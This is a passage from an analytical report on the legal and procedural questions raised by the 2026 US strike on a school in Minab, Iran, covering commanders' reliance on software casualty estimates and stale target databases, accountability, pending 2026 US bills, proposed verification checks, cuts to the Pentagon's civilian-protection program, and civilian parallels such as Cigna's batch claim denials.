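The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but customary law still applies to them. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a former senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, considers all three states bound by the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects and by the duty of constant care. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Akshaya Kumar (2026) of Human Rights Watch writes that the United States accepts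 the general rule on precautions as customary law.

States differ more over how hard a commander must look for information. Kumar writes that Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands read the rules as requiring accurate intelligence on protected sites and on civilians' daily patterns before an attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says people should judge targets in good faith on the information available to them at the time. Since 2023 it has also described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. On a narrow reading of that wording, an officer who checked only a single database entry that was wrong might comply.

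### Relying on a number nobody has explained

Suppose a commander reads in a file that a strike is expected to kill four civilians. Nobody has shown the commander how that estimate was made or how often such estimates are wrong.

In Just Security's *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts*, former senior law-of-war advisers to the US Army defend commanders' reliance on supplied information. They quote the commentary on the protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. The commentary accepts that people who order long-range attacks "cannot be expected to have personal knowledge of the objective." The advisers argue that the law requires reasonable judgment, and that nobody can guarantee that every intelligence assessment in a large campaign is correct.

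The same reasoning can apply to software. Commanders already rely on weapon radii that engineers worked out, and nobody expects them to repeat the blast tests. If a program has estimated casualties better than staff could with reference tables, ignoring it might be less careful than using it.

That argument holds only if someone has tested the program. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes that, under the same ICRC commentary, commanders must still assess how reliable their information is. It also cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, prepared for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal, which says commanders are expected to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. The article concludes that when software shapes a targeting decision, the duty to verify includes checking the software's reliability.

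A commander can meet that standard without understanding the code, but must know how wrong the estimate could be. In a hypothetical example, the files for two strikes both show an estimate of four deaths. For the first strike, tests show that an estimate of four nearly always means between two and six deaths. For the second, nine houses in ten hold four people, but the tenth holds 40 because displaced families have crowded into it. The second strike therefore has a one-in-ten chance of killing 40 people, and its average death toll is 7.6. The treaty prescribes no formula for "expected" harm, but a commander who would accept the first risk might well refuse the second.

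Relying on an unexplained number can be reasonable if the military has tested the method in similar conditions and nothing in the file looks odd. A commander can at least ask about the tests. If nobody tested the method, and there is time to check the number another way, relying on it is hard to call reasonable. The officers' accounts of the phone-based estimates in Gaza, which staff reportedly stopped verifying, describe something close to this.

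The duty also applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack. Albergotti reports that reviewers who had only outdated information, and did not compare old and new images, would have had little reason to doubt the Minab target. That may excuse the reviewers, but not whoever decided they would see only that information.

The treaty presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify whether a 10 percent chance of error counts as "doubt." The army's reported check of Lavender implied that about one name in ten was wrong. A soldier under fire may have to act on worse odds, but an officer choosing names from a list usually has time to look at the evidence on each one, and that error rate is a reason to do so.

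### Can a military be too busy to check?

What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. The difficulty comes when the attacker has chosen the timetable.

Boothby notes that the strike on Minab came on the first day of the war, after a long military build-up that gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose targets with care. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, finds the use of data that was years out of date hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible," since the site was fixed and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images.

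More broadly, a military should not be able to use its own schedule to excuse limited checking, because each faster program would then reduce the checking the law required. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that this could happen gradually, as lawyers come to treat high tempo as the norm when judging what is feasible or reasonable.

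Commanders can reply that they often have good military reasons for speed. A large opening attack may destroy missile launchers before they fire, and a delay could lead to deaths on the attacker's side. Kumar also acknowledges that the duty requires a military to be diligent, but not to do everything possible.

This reply is convincing for a launcher that may move tonight, but much weaker for an old building on a naval base, which planners could have left off the first day's list. They would have needed to show what they gained by striking that building before checking it.

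What is feasible also depends on rank. An officer who has one day to review 1,000 files may do everything feasible and still miss the school. The general who set the number and the deadline had other options, such as a shorter list. Kumar quotes commentators who say that, for this reason, the obligation to gather information can extend to the highest levels of command.

### Under the cut-off and still unlawful

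Applying a fixed casualty cut-off does not involve the comparison the law requires. In the earlier example of a militia headquarters, the estimate was 13 casualties by day and eight at night, so staff could approve either strike under a cut-off of 15.

The daytime strike could still be unlawful. If waiting until night would not disadvantage the attacker, the duty to choose methods that reduce civilian harm favors the night strike. Even eight casualties could be excessive if the militia had moved out and left only a storeroom behind. If the building was never a headquarters, the attack would be unlawful however low the casualty estimate. The night strike could also become unlawful, for example if a drone showed families sheltering in the school an hour beforehand and the commander went ahead anyway.

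HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, treats the cut-off as an example of the habit of letting numbers crowd out humanitarian judgment, and predicts that the speed and scale of AI will make this habit worse. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces it to the Vietnam War. Numbers are useful because a commander who has to read "13" before approving a strike can't treat the civilian harm as negligible. But somebody still has to ask what the strike would achieve. The Israeli officers and the IDF disagree about whether anyone asked that about junior suspects in Gaza.

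### How lawyers have judged the Minab strike

None of the published analyses disputes that the building was a school, but they disagree about the legal effect of an honest mistake. Gabor Rona, a law professor who helped draft the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, wrote one of the firmest analyses (Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*). Another is an interview with the researcher Marta Bo, Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

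| Analysis | Did the US break the law of war? | Was it a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Boothby | It appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects | Only if the attackers acted intentionally and with the required knowledge |
| Rona | Almost certainly, by failing to take precautions | Not clearly under international law, but yes under US law |
| Just Security, *When Intelligence Fails* | Yes, by failing to verify the target | Unlikely, though dereliction of duty is possible |
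| Kumar | Probably, by failing to take precautions | Possibly, if someone was reckless |
| Asser Institute | Yes, by failing to take precautions | Possibly, since gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness |
| Just Security, former Army advisers | Too early to say | Too early to say |

Rona doubts that the planners breached the duty to attack only military objectives if they honestly thought the building was part of the base. *When Intelligence Fails* treats an attack on a civilian building as a breach on its face, but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military as compliance. Both base their case mainly on the failure to verify the target.

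The rule against excessive harm did little to protect the children. Rona says it was not triggered, because the attackers foresaw no civilian harm to weigh.

Another question, raised in Just Security, is whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit, as the duty of constant care might require. Witness accounts differ on whether there was time to do so.

The former Army advisers objected that a bad outcome does not prove an unreasonable decision, and that critics had not shown why anyone should have distrusted the intelligence. The objection was fair in April. They added that a case for recklessness "might be viable" if someone had ignored alerts about the data. In July, CNN's sources said commanders had bypassed such alerts, according to The New Arab.

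The advisers define recklessness as being consciously aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. A warning that applied to most Iranian records would make recklessness hard to assess. In the earlier illustration, 18 of every 1,000 ten-year-old entries had become civilian sites. The risk for any one building is therefore 1.8 percent, which a commander might not call substantial, but the chance that a list of 100 such buildings includes at least one civilian site is about 84 percent. A court would have to decide whether to assess the risk for each building or for the whole list. If it considered only single buildings, a commander could strike a thousand unchecked targets, nearly certain of hitting civilian sites, without being reckless about any of them.

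Even proof of recklessness might not be enough for a conviction, because courts define the crime differently. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and its drafters left out the failure to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. According to Kumar, "willfully" generally means deliberately in US military law.

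Rona's argument under US law relies on the War Crimes Act, which incorporates a 1907 rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The rule does not list schools, but Rona says including them is no stretch. The former advisers think a reckless attack decision falls outside the Act. Just Security notes that the Act exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks. Rona's reading is possible but untested on facts like these.

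Bo goes further than the evidence when she says it would be difficult to argue that the planners neither intended an unlawful attack nor accepted the risk of one. An obvious, foreseeable mistake can show extreme carelessness, but the reporting so far indicates that the planners believed they were hitting a base.

A trial is unlikely for now. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and Rona sees no prospect of a criminal investigation under the present administration. A later administration could still prosecute, because the War Crimes Act allows the death penalty when victims die, and capital cases have no time limit. Precedent is discouraging for the families. After US forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but said the term "war crimes"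 was typically reserved for intentional acts.

In Boothby's view, Iran appears to have breached Article 58 by placing the school so close to a military compound. The article requires states to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of attack. A breach by Iran would not release the attacker from the duty to verify the target.

### Who answers for a bad estimate?

A state is responsible for unlawful acts by its forces, no matter which office made the mistake, and must make full reparation for them, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) sets out. Holding an individual responsible is harder when each person handled only part of the file.

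Commanders and policymakers had the most control over the size of the list and the time for review. Rona thinks people who set the policies behind the strike may be easier to prosecute than whoever launched the missile, if they knew or should have known that those policies would lead to unlawful deaths.

*When Intelligence Fails* considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge against analysts and targeting officers, since a prosecutor would have to prove only that someone negligently failed to do a job they knew was theirs. But the offense applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst could not be charged with it. A military lawyer who reviewed the same stale record would have had little chance of finding the error.

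The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) may have known about the problem in its target database for years, though this rests on one person's testimony. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former DIA analyst says staff routinely warned their superiors about facility records that had gone years without review. Internal rules reportedly required the agency to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but the analyst says its leaders considered less upkeep acceptable. According to The Decoder, a DIA spokesperson who was asked about flaws in the database replied in general terms that its analysts work thoroughly.

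The software supplier faces the least legal risk. Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of a defect. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Bo holds the military responsible for configuration, arguing that planners choose which datasets the platform uses and that failing to ensure the data is recent would itself breach the duty of precaution.

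The analyst can therefore say they followed the database, the commander that they trusted the analyst, and the supplier that it only displayed the record. Crootof argues that the law leaves a gap for genuine accidents, because neither a person nor a state is liable without a wrongful act, and proposes a way to compensate civilians without having to prove a crime.

### US policy and the 2026 bills

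US policy has more specific rules for autonomous weapons than for software that advises people. Directive 3000.09, a 2023 Pentagon policy, requires human oversight of autonomous weapons, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A casualty estimate that a person reads before approving a strike is not an autonomous weapon, but the law of war and the Pentagon's policies on civilian harm still apply to the strike. Kumar cites a ProPublica finding that the Pentagon has dismantled 90 percent of the teams that worked on reducing that harm. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the legal research institute LawAI.

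Several proposals in 2026 would go further. The table lists the parts of these proposals that relate most closely to computed estimates, based on Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual defense policy bill.

| Proposal | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Senate NDAA, section 1647 | For autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting: commanders able to supervise and intervene, two risk tiers, realistic testing, and a record of failures |
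| House NDAA, section 1524 | An update of Directive 3000.09 to cover software that supports or materially influences decisions to use force, with rules on testing, audits and human responsibility |
| House NDAA, section 1502 | A program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Testing with a realistic civilian presence, and a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
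| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Keeping records of targeting decisions |

The last three are separate Senate bills. One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 2 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the only Senate version was still the committee's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). None of these provisions was law then. Congress usually votes on a compromise text in December or January, and negotiators can drop provisions from either version.

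House section 1524 would matter most to a commander looking at an unexplained number, because it explicitly covers decision-support software and calls for traceability. As Just Security describes the proposals, none specifies how much time or information a reviewer must have or addresses the tempo of a campaign, and none appears to require an error range beside a casualty estimate.

Critics also dislike the vague wording. One told Responsible Statecraft that requiring "appropriate" human judgment without defining it leaves a loophole that could make a law meaningless. The Senate NDAA defines "ultimate human responsibility" in more detail, and its definition includes understanding the weapon's operational context. But an officer could understand that context and still not know where a casualty estimate came from.

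### Red Cross and UN positions

International proposals have a similar gap. In March, the ICRC (2026) repeated its call for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its definition of these weapons does not cover Maven or Lavender because, according to their users, both systems leave approval to a person.

The ICRC regards such software as subject to humanitarian law. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI cover decision-support systems and confirm that humanitarian law applies to all means and methods of warfare. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, it recommended building on existing law and adding legal instruments, guidance or policy where a particular use of AI creates a specific risk.

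*Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch paper written for states' June 2026 discussions of military AI at the UN, warns that civilian protection could gradually weaken as states accept statistical outputs in place of legal assessments. On Minab, UN human rights experts have called for an urgent, independent investigation and accountability for any violations.

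## Which checks could keep up, and what would they cost?

Most of the bills and legal arguments concern who approves a strike and who is accountable for it. But the person approving a strike can stop a bad one only if they learn of the error in time, and several kinds of check might make that possible. The times in the table are rough and are based on the earlier assumption that re-vetting one target takes four hours.

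| Check | Error it catches | Time it adds before a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on records | Stale records | None if staff re-vet in advance, otherwise about four hours |
| Automatic comparison with maps and images | Buildings that have changed use | Seconds, plus four hours for each target it flags |
| Second casualty estimate | Wrong occupancy estimates | An hour or more of observation |
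| A range in place of one number | Estimates that look more certain than they are | Almost none |
| Sample audit of the target list | A high overall rate of wrong targets | None for most targets |
| Limit on approvals per reviewer | Rubber-stamp approval | Depends on the limit and the number of reviewers |
| Comparison of estimates with results | Estimates that are regularly too low | None |
| Stop rule after grave harm | Repeats of the same error | A pause in similar strikes |

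### Making old records expire

The New Arab reported that the Pentagon's targeting platform had alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence on Iran, but commanders bypassed them. If records had expiry dates, the platform would instead block any target with an expired record until an analyst had re-vetted it.

This works only if re-vetting means looking at the building. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school in Minab "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after an analyst raised concerns in 2019. If each revalidation had restarted the time limit, the school's record could still have been in date when the war began. The time limit should run from the date of the newest image an analyst has examined, and the analyst should have to write down what the building appears to be.

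The analyst time needed for re-vetting depends on how often records expire. In the earlier illustration, 2 percent of sites changed use each year, and one change in ten turned a military site into a civilian one. The next table applies those rates to a database of 10,000 sites, assuming that an analyst works 1,800 hours a year and that re-vetting never misses a change.

| Staff re-vet each site every | Analysts needed | Civilian sites per 1,000 records, on average |
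|---|---|---|
| Year | 22 | 1 |
| 3 years | 7 | 3 |
| 5 years | 4 | 5 |
| 10 years | 2 | 9 |

Even yearly checks leave about one civilian site in every 1,000 records, because some buildings change use soon after a check. But 22 analysts is a small team for a database that could supply a whole air campaign.

If this rule fails, the most likely cause is a general waiver. If thousands of records expired a few weeks before a war, commanders would face the same choice they faced over Iran and might decide the same way. It would be safer to let a senior officer waive the date for one target at a time, with a written reason. This is partly meant to make signing 600 waivers tedious.

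### Comparing targets with maps and images

Some of the evidence about the Minab school was free. Public satellite images showed the changes, and the Associated Press found that online maps labeled the building as a school and that the school had a website. A program could check every target against sources like these overnight and send only the mismatches to an analyst.

Suppose 18 of 1,000 targets are civilian sites, as in the earlier example of ten-year-old records. The program flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the military sites. Analysts receive 114 files, 16 of which are for civilian sites. At four hours per file, 57 analysts could re-vet them in one shift, compared with 500 for the whole list, but the program would miss the other two civilian sites.

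In that example, about one flag in seven is right, which should be enough to keep analysts paying attention. On a well-kept list with only one civilian site per 1,000, the same program would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one, and people ignore alarms that are wrong that often. The check is therefore most useful on a neglected list, and it needs a much lower rate of false alarms on a well-kept one.

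A software checker can also make the same mistakes as the first system. If it is given the label "barracks" before it analyzes the image, it may classify a new wall as better security, so it should analyze the image without the label. Public maps can also be wrong, because they omit many clinics and an enemy could mark a base as a school. A map label should therefore prompt a person to review the target rather than cause software to drop it automatically.

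US forces have built part of such a system. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes a layer of civilian data for the Maven Smart System. The center also developed an AI assistant. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent. The report gives no error rate, so it is unclear whether the faster check caught as much as the slower one.

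### A second estimate and a range

Neither of these checks would correct a bad head count. To correct one, a second analyst could estimate the number of people in the building from different data, without seeing the first figure. If the first estimate came from phone signals, the second could come from an hour of drone video. An analyst who has seen the first figure may settle on a number close to it.

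A second estimate would also reduce the number of strikes that pass the cut-off only because the estimate was too low. In the earlier nine-case example, buildings held 10, 20 or 30 people and the cut-off was 20. With one estimate, a third of the strikes on buildings holding 30 people passed. If two independent estimates must both be 20 or less, only a ninth pass. Among the approved strikes, the higher estimate averages 13.9 people and the true number averages 14.3, so the gap between estimate and truth almost closes.

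The stricter rule makes the attacker lose more permitted targets. It blocks five in nine strikes on buildings that hold exactly 20 people, which the cut-off allows, while a single estimate blocks three in nine. Watching each of 1,000 targets for an hour would take 20 drones a little over two days, working around the clock. If both estimates rely on the same phone data, most of the benefit of the second one disappears. A second head count also does not show whether the man on the target list is a civilian.

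Reporting a range instead of a single figure takes fewer resources. In the earlier Gaza illustration, 100 people were sheltering in five of 20 houses, and the phone model gave five people for every house. A more accurate entry for each house would have been "0 to 20, with a one-in-four chance of 20." If the cut-off were 15, an officer could approve a strike based on the single figure, but the range would show a one-in-four chance of exceeding the limit. The rule has to specify which end of the range counts, or staff will pick whichever end suits them.

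Someone also has to test how often the ranges contain the true number. A "90 percent" range that contains it only 60 percent of the time makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The Pentagon has had trouble even standardizing the terms that planners and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. Its 2022 plan on civilian harm told the Joint Staff to do this, but Department of Defense OIG (2026), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that the resulting steps might not meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff disputed that finding.

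### What a sample can prove

Israel's army reportedly checked several hundred of the names that Lavender had selected and found 90 percent of them correct. Suppose the sample was exactly 300. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share right × share wrong ÷ sample size)

If 90 percent of a sample of 300 names are right, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 87 to 93 percent. An interval calculated this way contains the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. On a list of 37,000 names, this range corresponds to roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. The table shows the intervals for other sample sizes, also assuming that 90 percent of the sample is right.

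| Names sampled | 95% interval for the share right | Wrong names on a list of 37,000 | Hours at four per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% to 96% | 1,500 to 5,900 | 400 |
| 300 | 87% to 93% | 2,400 to 5,000 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 3,000 to 4,400 | 4,000 |

A bigger sample narrows the interval but leaves nearly all the wrong names on the list. If 3,700 names are wrong, a check of 300 will find about 30 of them. The audit can show a commander that the list is too unreliable to use without checking each name, but it doesn't replace that checking.

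Even if a random sample of 300 names contains no errors, about 1 percent of the list could still be wrong, which would be 370 people here. At that error rate, the chance of drawing 300 names with no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Sampling is also unreliable for finding rare errors. If the school in Minab was the only civilian site among 1,000 targets, a random sample of 300 would have had a 70 percent chance of missing it.

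The sample also doesn't apply to names that enter the list after a commander lowers the threshold. In the earlier invented example, 90 percent of the people with the highest scores were fighters, but only half of those in the next group were. A new sample of 30 names from that second group would show the difference. If half of them were fighters, the interval would run from about 32 to 68 percent, far below 90. At four hours per name, 15 analysts could finish the check in one shift. For a list of people, this may be the most useful check for the time it takes, provided staff repeat it whenever anyone changes the threshold, the definition of a target or the software.

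All of these intervals are valid only if the auditors judge each name correctly. If the auditors miss a third of the wrong names, perhaps because they use the same phone records as the software, they will measure a true error rate of 15 percent as 10 percent.

### A limit on approvals

A limit on how many targets each reviewer can approve per shift would guard against 20-second approvals. If the limit were 16 in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer could spend half an hour on each target, and a list of 1,000 would need 63 reviewers to finish in one shift. The software could enforce the limit by counting each reviewer's approvals.

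But a reviewer could approve a target in 20 seconds and spend the rest of the half hour on something else, and a commander could meet the quota by appointing 63 people who know nothing about images. Even a full half-hour review would achieve little if everything in the file came from the same wrong record.

To find out whether reviewers use the time, a military could plant files with known errors among the real ones. If a team catches 12 of 20, its catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 percent. That is imprecise, but it would distinguish a careful team from one that approves everything. Planting errors would also make them more common, which should help keep reviewers alert. The test files would need a lock to keep them from ever reaching an aircraft.

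### After the strike

Comparing casualty estimates with results adds no delay, and without it nobody can know whether the estimated ranges are accurate. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said he knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" that US forces had used against Iran, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran.

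No military could investigate that many strikes one by one. The Department of War report describes a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which found that large wars may require broader assessments instead of one for each incident. A broad assessment could show how many civilians died in a city, but not which casualty estimates were wrong. A military could instead study a random sample of strikes in depth and investigate every credible report of many deaths. It would need both, because a random sample of 300 from about 13,500 strikes would have only a 2 percent chance of including the one on the school.

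Official counts can come closer to outside ones than they did in Raqqa or Somalia. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). ProPublica attributes all 153 deaths to that spring's air campaign in Yemen, where Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 deaths. The official figure is about two thirds of the outside one, compared with less than a quarter for Raqqa.

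Hudson wants Congress to impose a stop rule. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the targeting system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public account of the system's role. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended re-testing or suspending military AI systems when there are doubts about their reliability, safety or legality.

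Hudson compares the rule to an "error budget" in software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. The comparison is loose because an error budget allows some rate of failure, while a single event could trigger this rule. A halt would give staff time to find out whether the same fault affects other targets on the list. It would not mean that the process was bad, because even a careful process will probably produce at least one disaster in a large war. If each strike has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 13,500 strikes have a 74 percent chance of causing at least one.

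How much a suspension would disrupt a campaign depends on which missions count as comparable. Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, so suspending it would have stopped most of the campaign. A commander who expects that has a strong motive to dispute the evidence. A narrower rule could have frozen only strikes on fixed sites that nobody had recently re-vetted. A CNN source quoted by The New Arab said officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened. By then, US forces had already struck thousands of other targets. A halt would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it could have protected any other mislabeled sites still on the list.

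Someone outside the command should decide whether the evidence is credible. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon adviser, told ProPublica that every command's first response is "No, we didn't kill civilians." An enemy could invent reports to trigger a halt, so the first pause should last only as long as staff need to examine images of the site.

### What delay costs

Opponents of extra oversight argue that the law and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that more layers "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly, ProPublica reported in March. How much such an effect would matter depends heavily on whether the target can move.

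Suppose mobile missile launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and leave at random times. A two-minute check would let about 6 percent of them escape. A ten-minute check would lose 28 percent, and an hour's check 86 percent. If each escaped launcher goes on to kill one person and each strike on a wrongly identified vehicle kills four, the two-minute check costs six lives per 100 launchers. It saves lives overall only if it prevents at least two wrong strikes. The ten-minute check would have to prevent more than seven. (All these figures are invented, and a real launcher could kill far more than one person.)

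A building that has stood for decades will usually be there after any of these checks.

| Objection | Fixed buildings | Moving targets |
|---|---|---|
| Delay lets the target escape and may cost lives | Weak, since staff can check months ahead, except when a building suddenly becomes urgent | Strong for any check that takes more than a few minutes |
| People ignore frequent alarms | Strong on a well-kept list, though staff can work through the flags before a war | Strong, because nobody has time to sort true alarms from false ones |
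| Software checkers share the first system's blind spots | Moderate, since old images, public maps and observers can supply separate data | Often strong, because one sensor may supply everything known about the target |

A man targeted at home belongs partly in each column. He may leave within the hour, but his house doesn't move, so staff can find out in advance who normally lives there. They still have to look to know who is sheltering there on a given night.

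For launchers and vehicles, there is time for little more than a quick second look between detection and attack. Most of the protection for civilians has to come earlier, from testing the software in similar terrain and setting strict rules on what officers may attack, or later, from honest counts of the dead. The short time available for launchers doesn't justify skipping checks on buildings on the same list, since a commander could put the buildings through a separate, slower process.

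### The program the Pentagon built and cut

The Pentagon had started to build several of these checks. In August 2022, a year after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul, it adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 133 actions. Nearly 200 people eventually worked on the program, some at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and others in teams at the regional commands. Before strikes, the teams were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, and to check the no-strike list.

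Some staff worked as a "red team," looking for reasons a plan might be wrong, such as a mistaken target. The Army restarted a training course for red teams in 2023. The program was also building a database to record civilian harm in a standard form, which would have made it easier to compare estimates with results.

Progress was slow even before the cuts. The Defense Department's inspector general found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Officials from 14 parts of the department said they had trouble hiring qualified people. Only three of the ten combatant commands showed that their war plans even partly addressed the civilian environment.

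Early in 2025, Hegseth gave commanders three options for the civilian-protection program: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the program. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commands chose the first option, which kept the most staff, and that two rejected all three. CENTCOM warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification." Army leaders called the program redundant and wanted to end it.

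The cuts went deeper than the option most commanders chose. By the time the war with Iran began, about two dozen people remained, some of them part-time. The center's staff had fallen from about 40 to nine during 2025, and the Army had stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. According to the inspector general, Hegseth had not announced a formal decision by April 2026.

Accounts differ on the size of CENTCOM's own team. ProPublica says it fell from 16 people to one, although the command had said it needed at least nine. An earlier ProPublica article says the team started with ten people and that the military refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. A CENTCOM spokesman denied to the Associated Press in March that only one person had the job, but The Intercept attributes the figure of one to Cooper, CENTCOM's commander.

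Former staff told ProPublica that the full program could have made a difference in Iran, because its teams would have started mapping civilian sites and updating the no-strike list months before the war. This is plausible, since those tasks address the kind of error made in Minab. But the school's record was also wrong in 2023 and 2024, when the program was growing, and Bryant has said that colleagues knew at the time that the no-strike list was out of date. More staff would have made it more likely, but not certain, that someone would find the school.

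Cost is a weak argument against restoring the program. The whole effort, including $7 million for the center, cost about $80 million a year, or roughly $400,000 per person. At that rate, the 22 analysts needed to re-vet 10,000 sites every year would cost about $9 million.

In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting the program with 70 full-time staff, about as many as the 65 percent cut would have left. Under his proposal, regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026) cited a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon was moving toward restoring as many as half of the lost posts. At the end of August, the Pentagon was still exploring a partial restoration, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's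 *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States sent no delegation in September when a group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat.

According to Colby's memo, 70 people could handle investigations of civilian harm, reports to Congress and payments to those harmed, all of which come after a strike.

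## What happens when other fast systems need human approval?

Civilian organizations also ask people to approve decisions that software prepares quickly. Doctors at the US insurer Cigna signed denials in batches, Australia's Robodebt scheme replaced checks on welfare debts with income averaging, and programmers who supervise AI agents approve nearly all of the agents' proposed actions. These systems are better documented publicly than any air campaign because the people affected could complain or sue, and one developer published its own data. The Cigna and Robodebt cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often human approval fails.

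### Cigna: 300,000 denials in 100 hours

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company keeps a list of the tests and treatments it will pay for with each illness, and software checks each bill against it. If the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis, the software marks the bill for denial as not medically necessary, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023 and calculated from internal documents that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

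At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 80 doctors for the two months.

Removing the review also increased the number of denials. Former executives told ProPublica that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process when a nurse and a doctor both looked at it, so Cigna paid many of the smaller bills. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each proper review had cost $200, the total would have been about $3.6 million, more than the denials were expected to save. Cigna added the test. Something similar reportedly happened in Gaza, where junior suspects had not been worth an officer's time until software made each name quick to process.

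Nobody outside Cigna knows what share of the denials was wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the list, said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment.

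Appeals would reveal few of the errors. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Suppose that 20 percent of the 300,000 denials were wrong (an invented rate), that patients with good and bad claims were equally likely to appeal, and that every justified appeal succeeded. Cigna would then correct 3,000 mistakes and leave 57,000. It would also see only 1 percent of its denials reversed, and could take that as a sign that the list was accurate.

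Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer examined the case and overturned the decision, seven months after the test.

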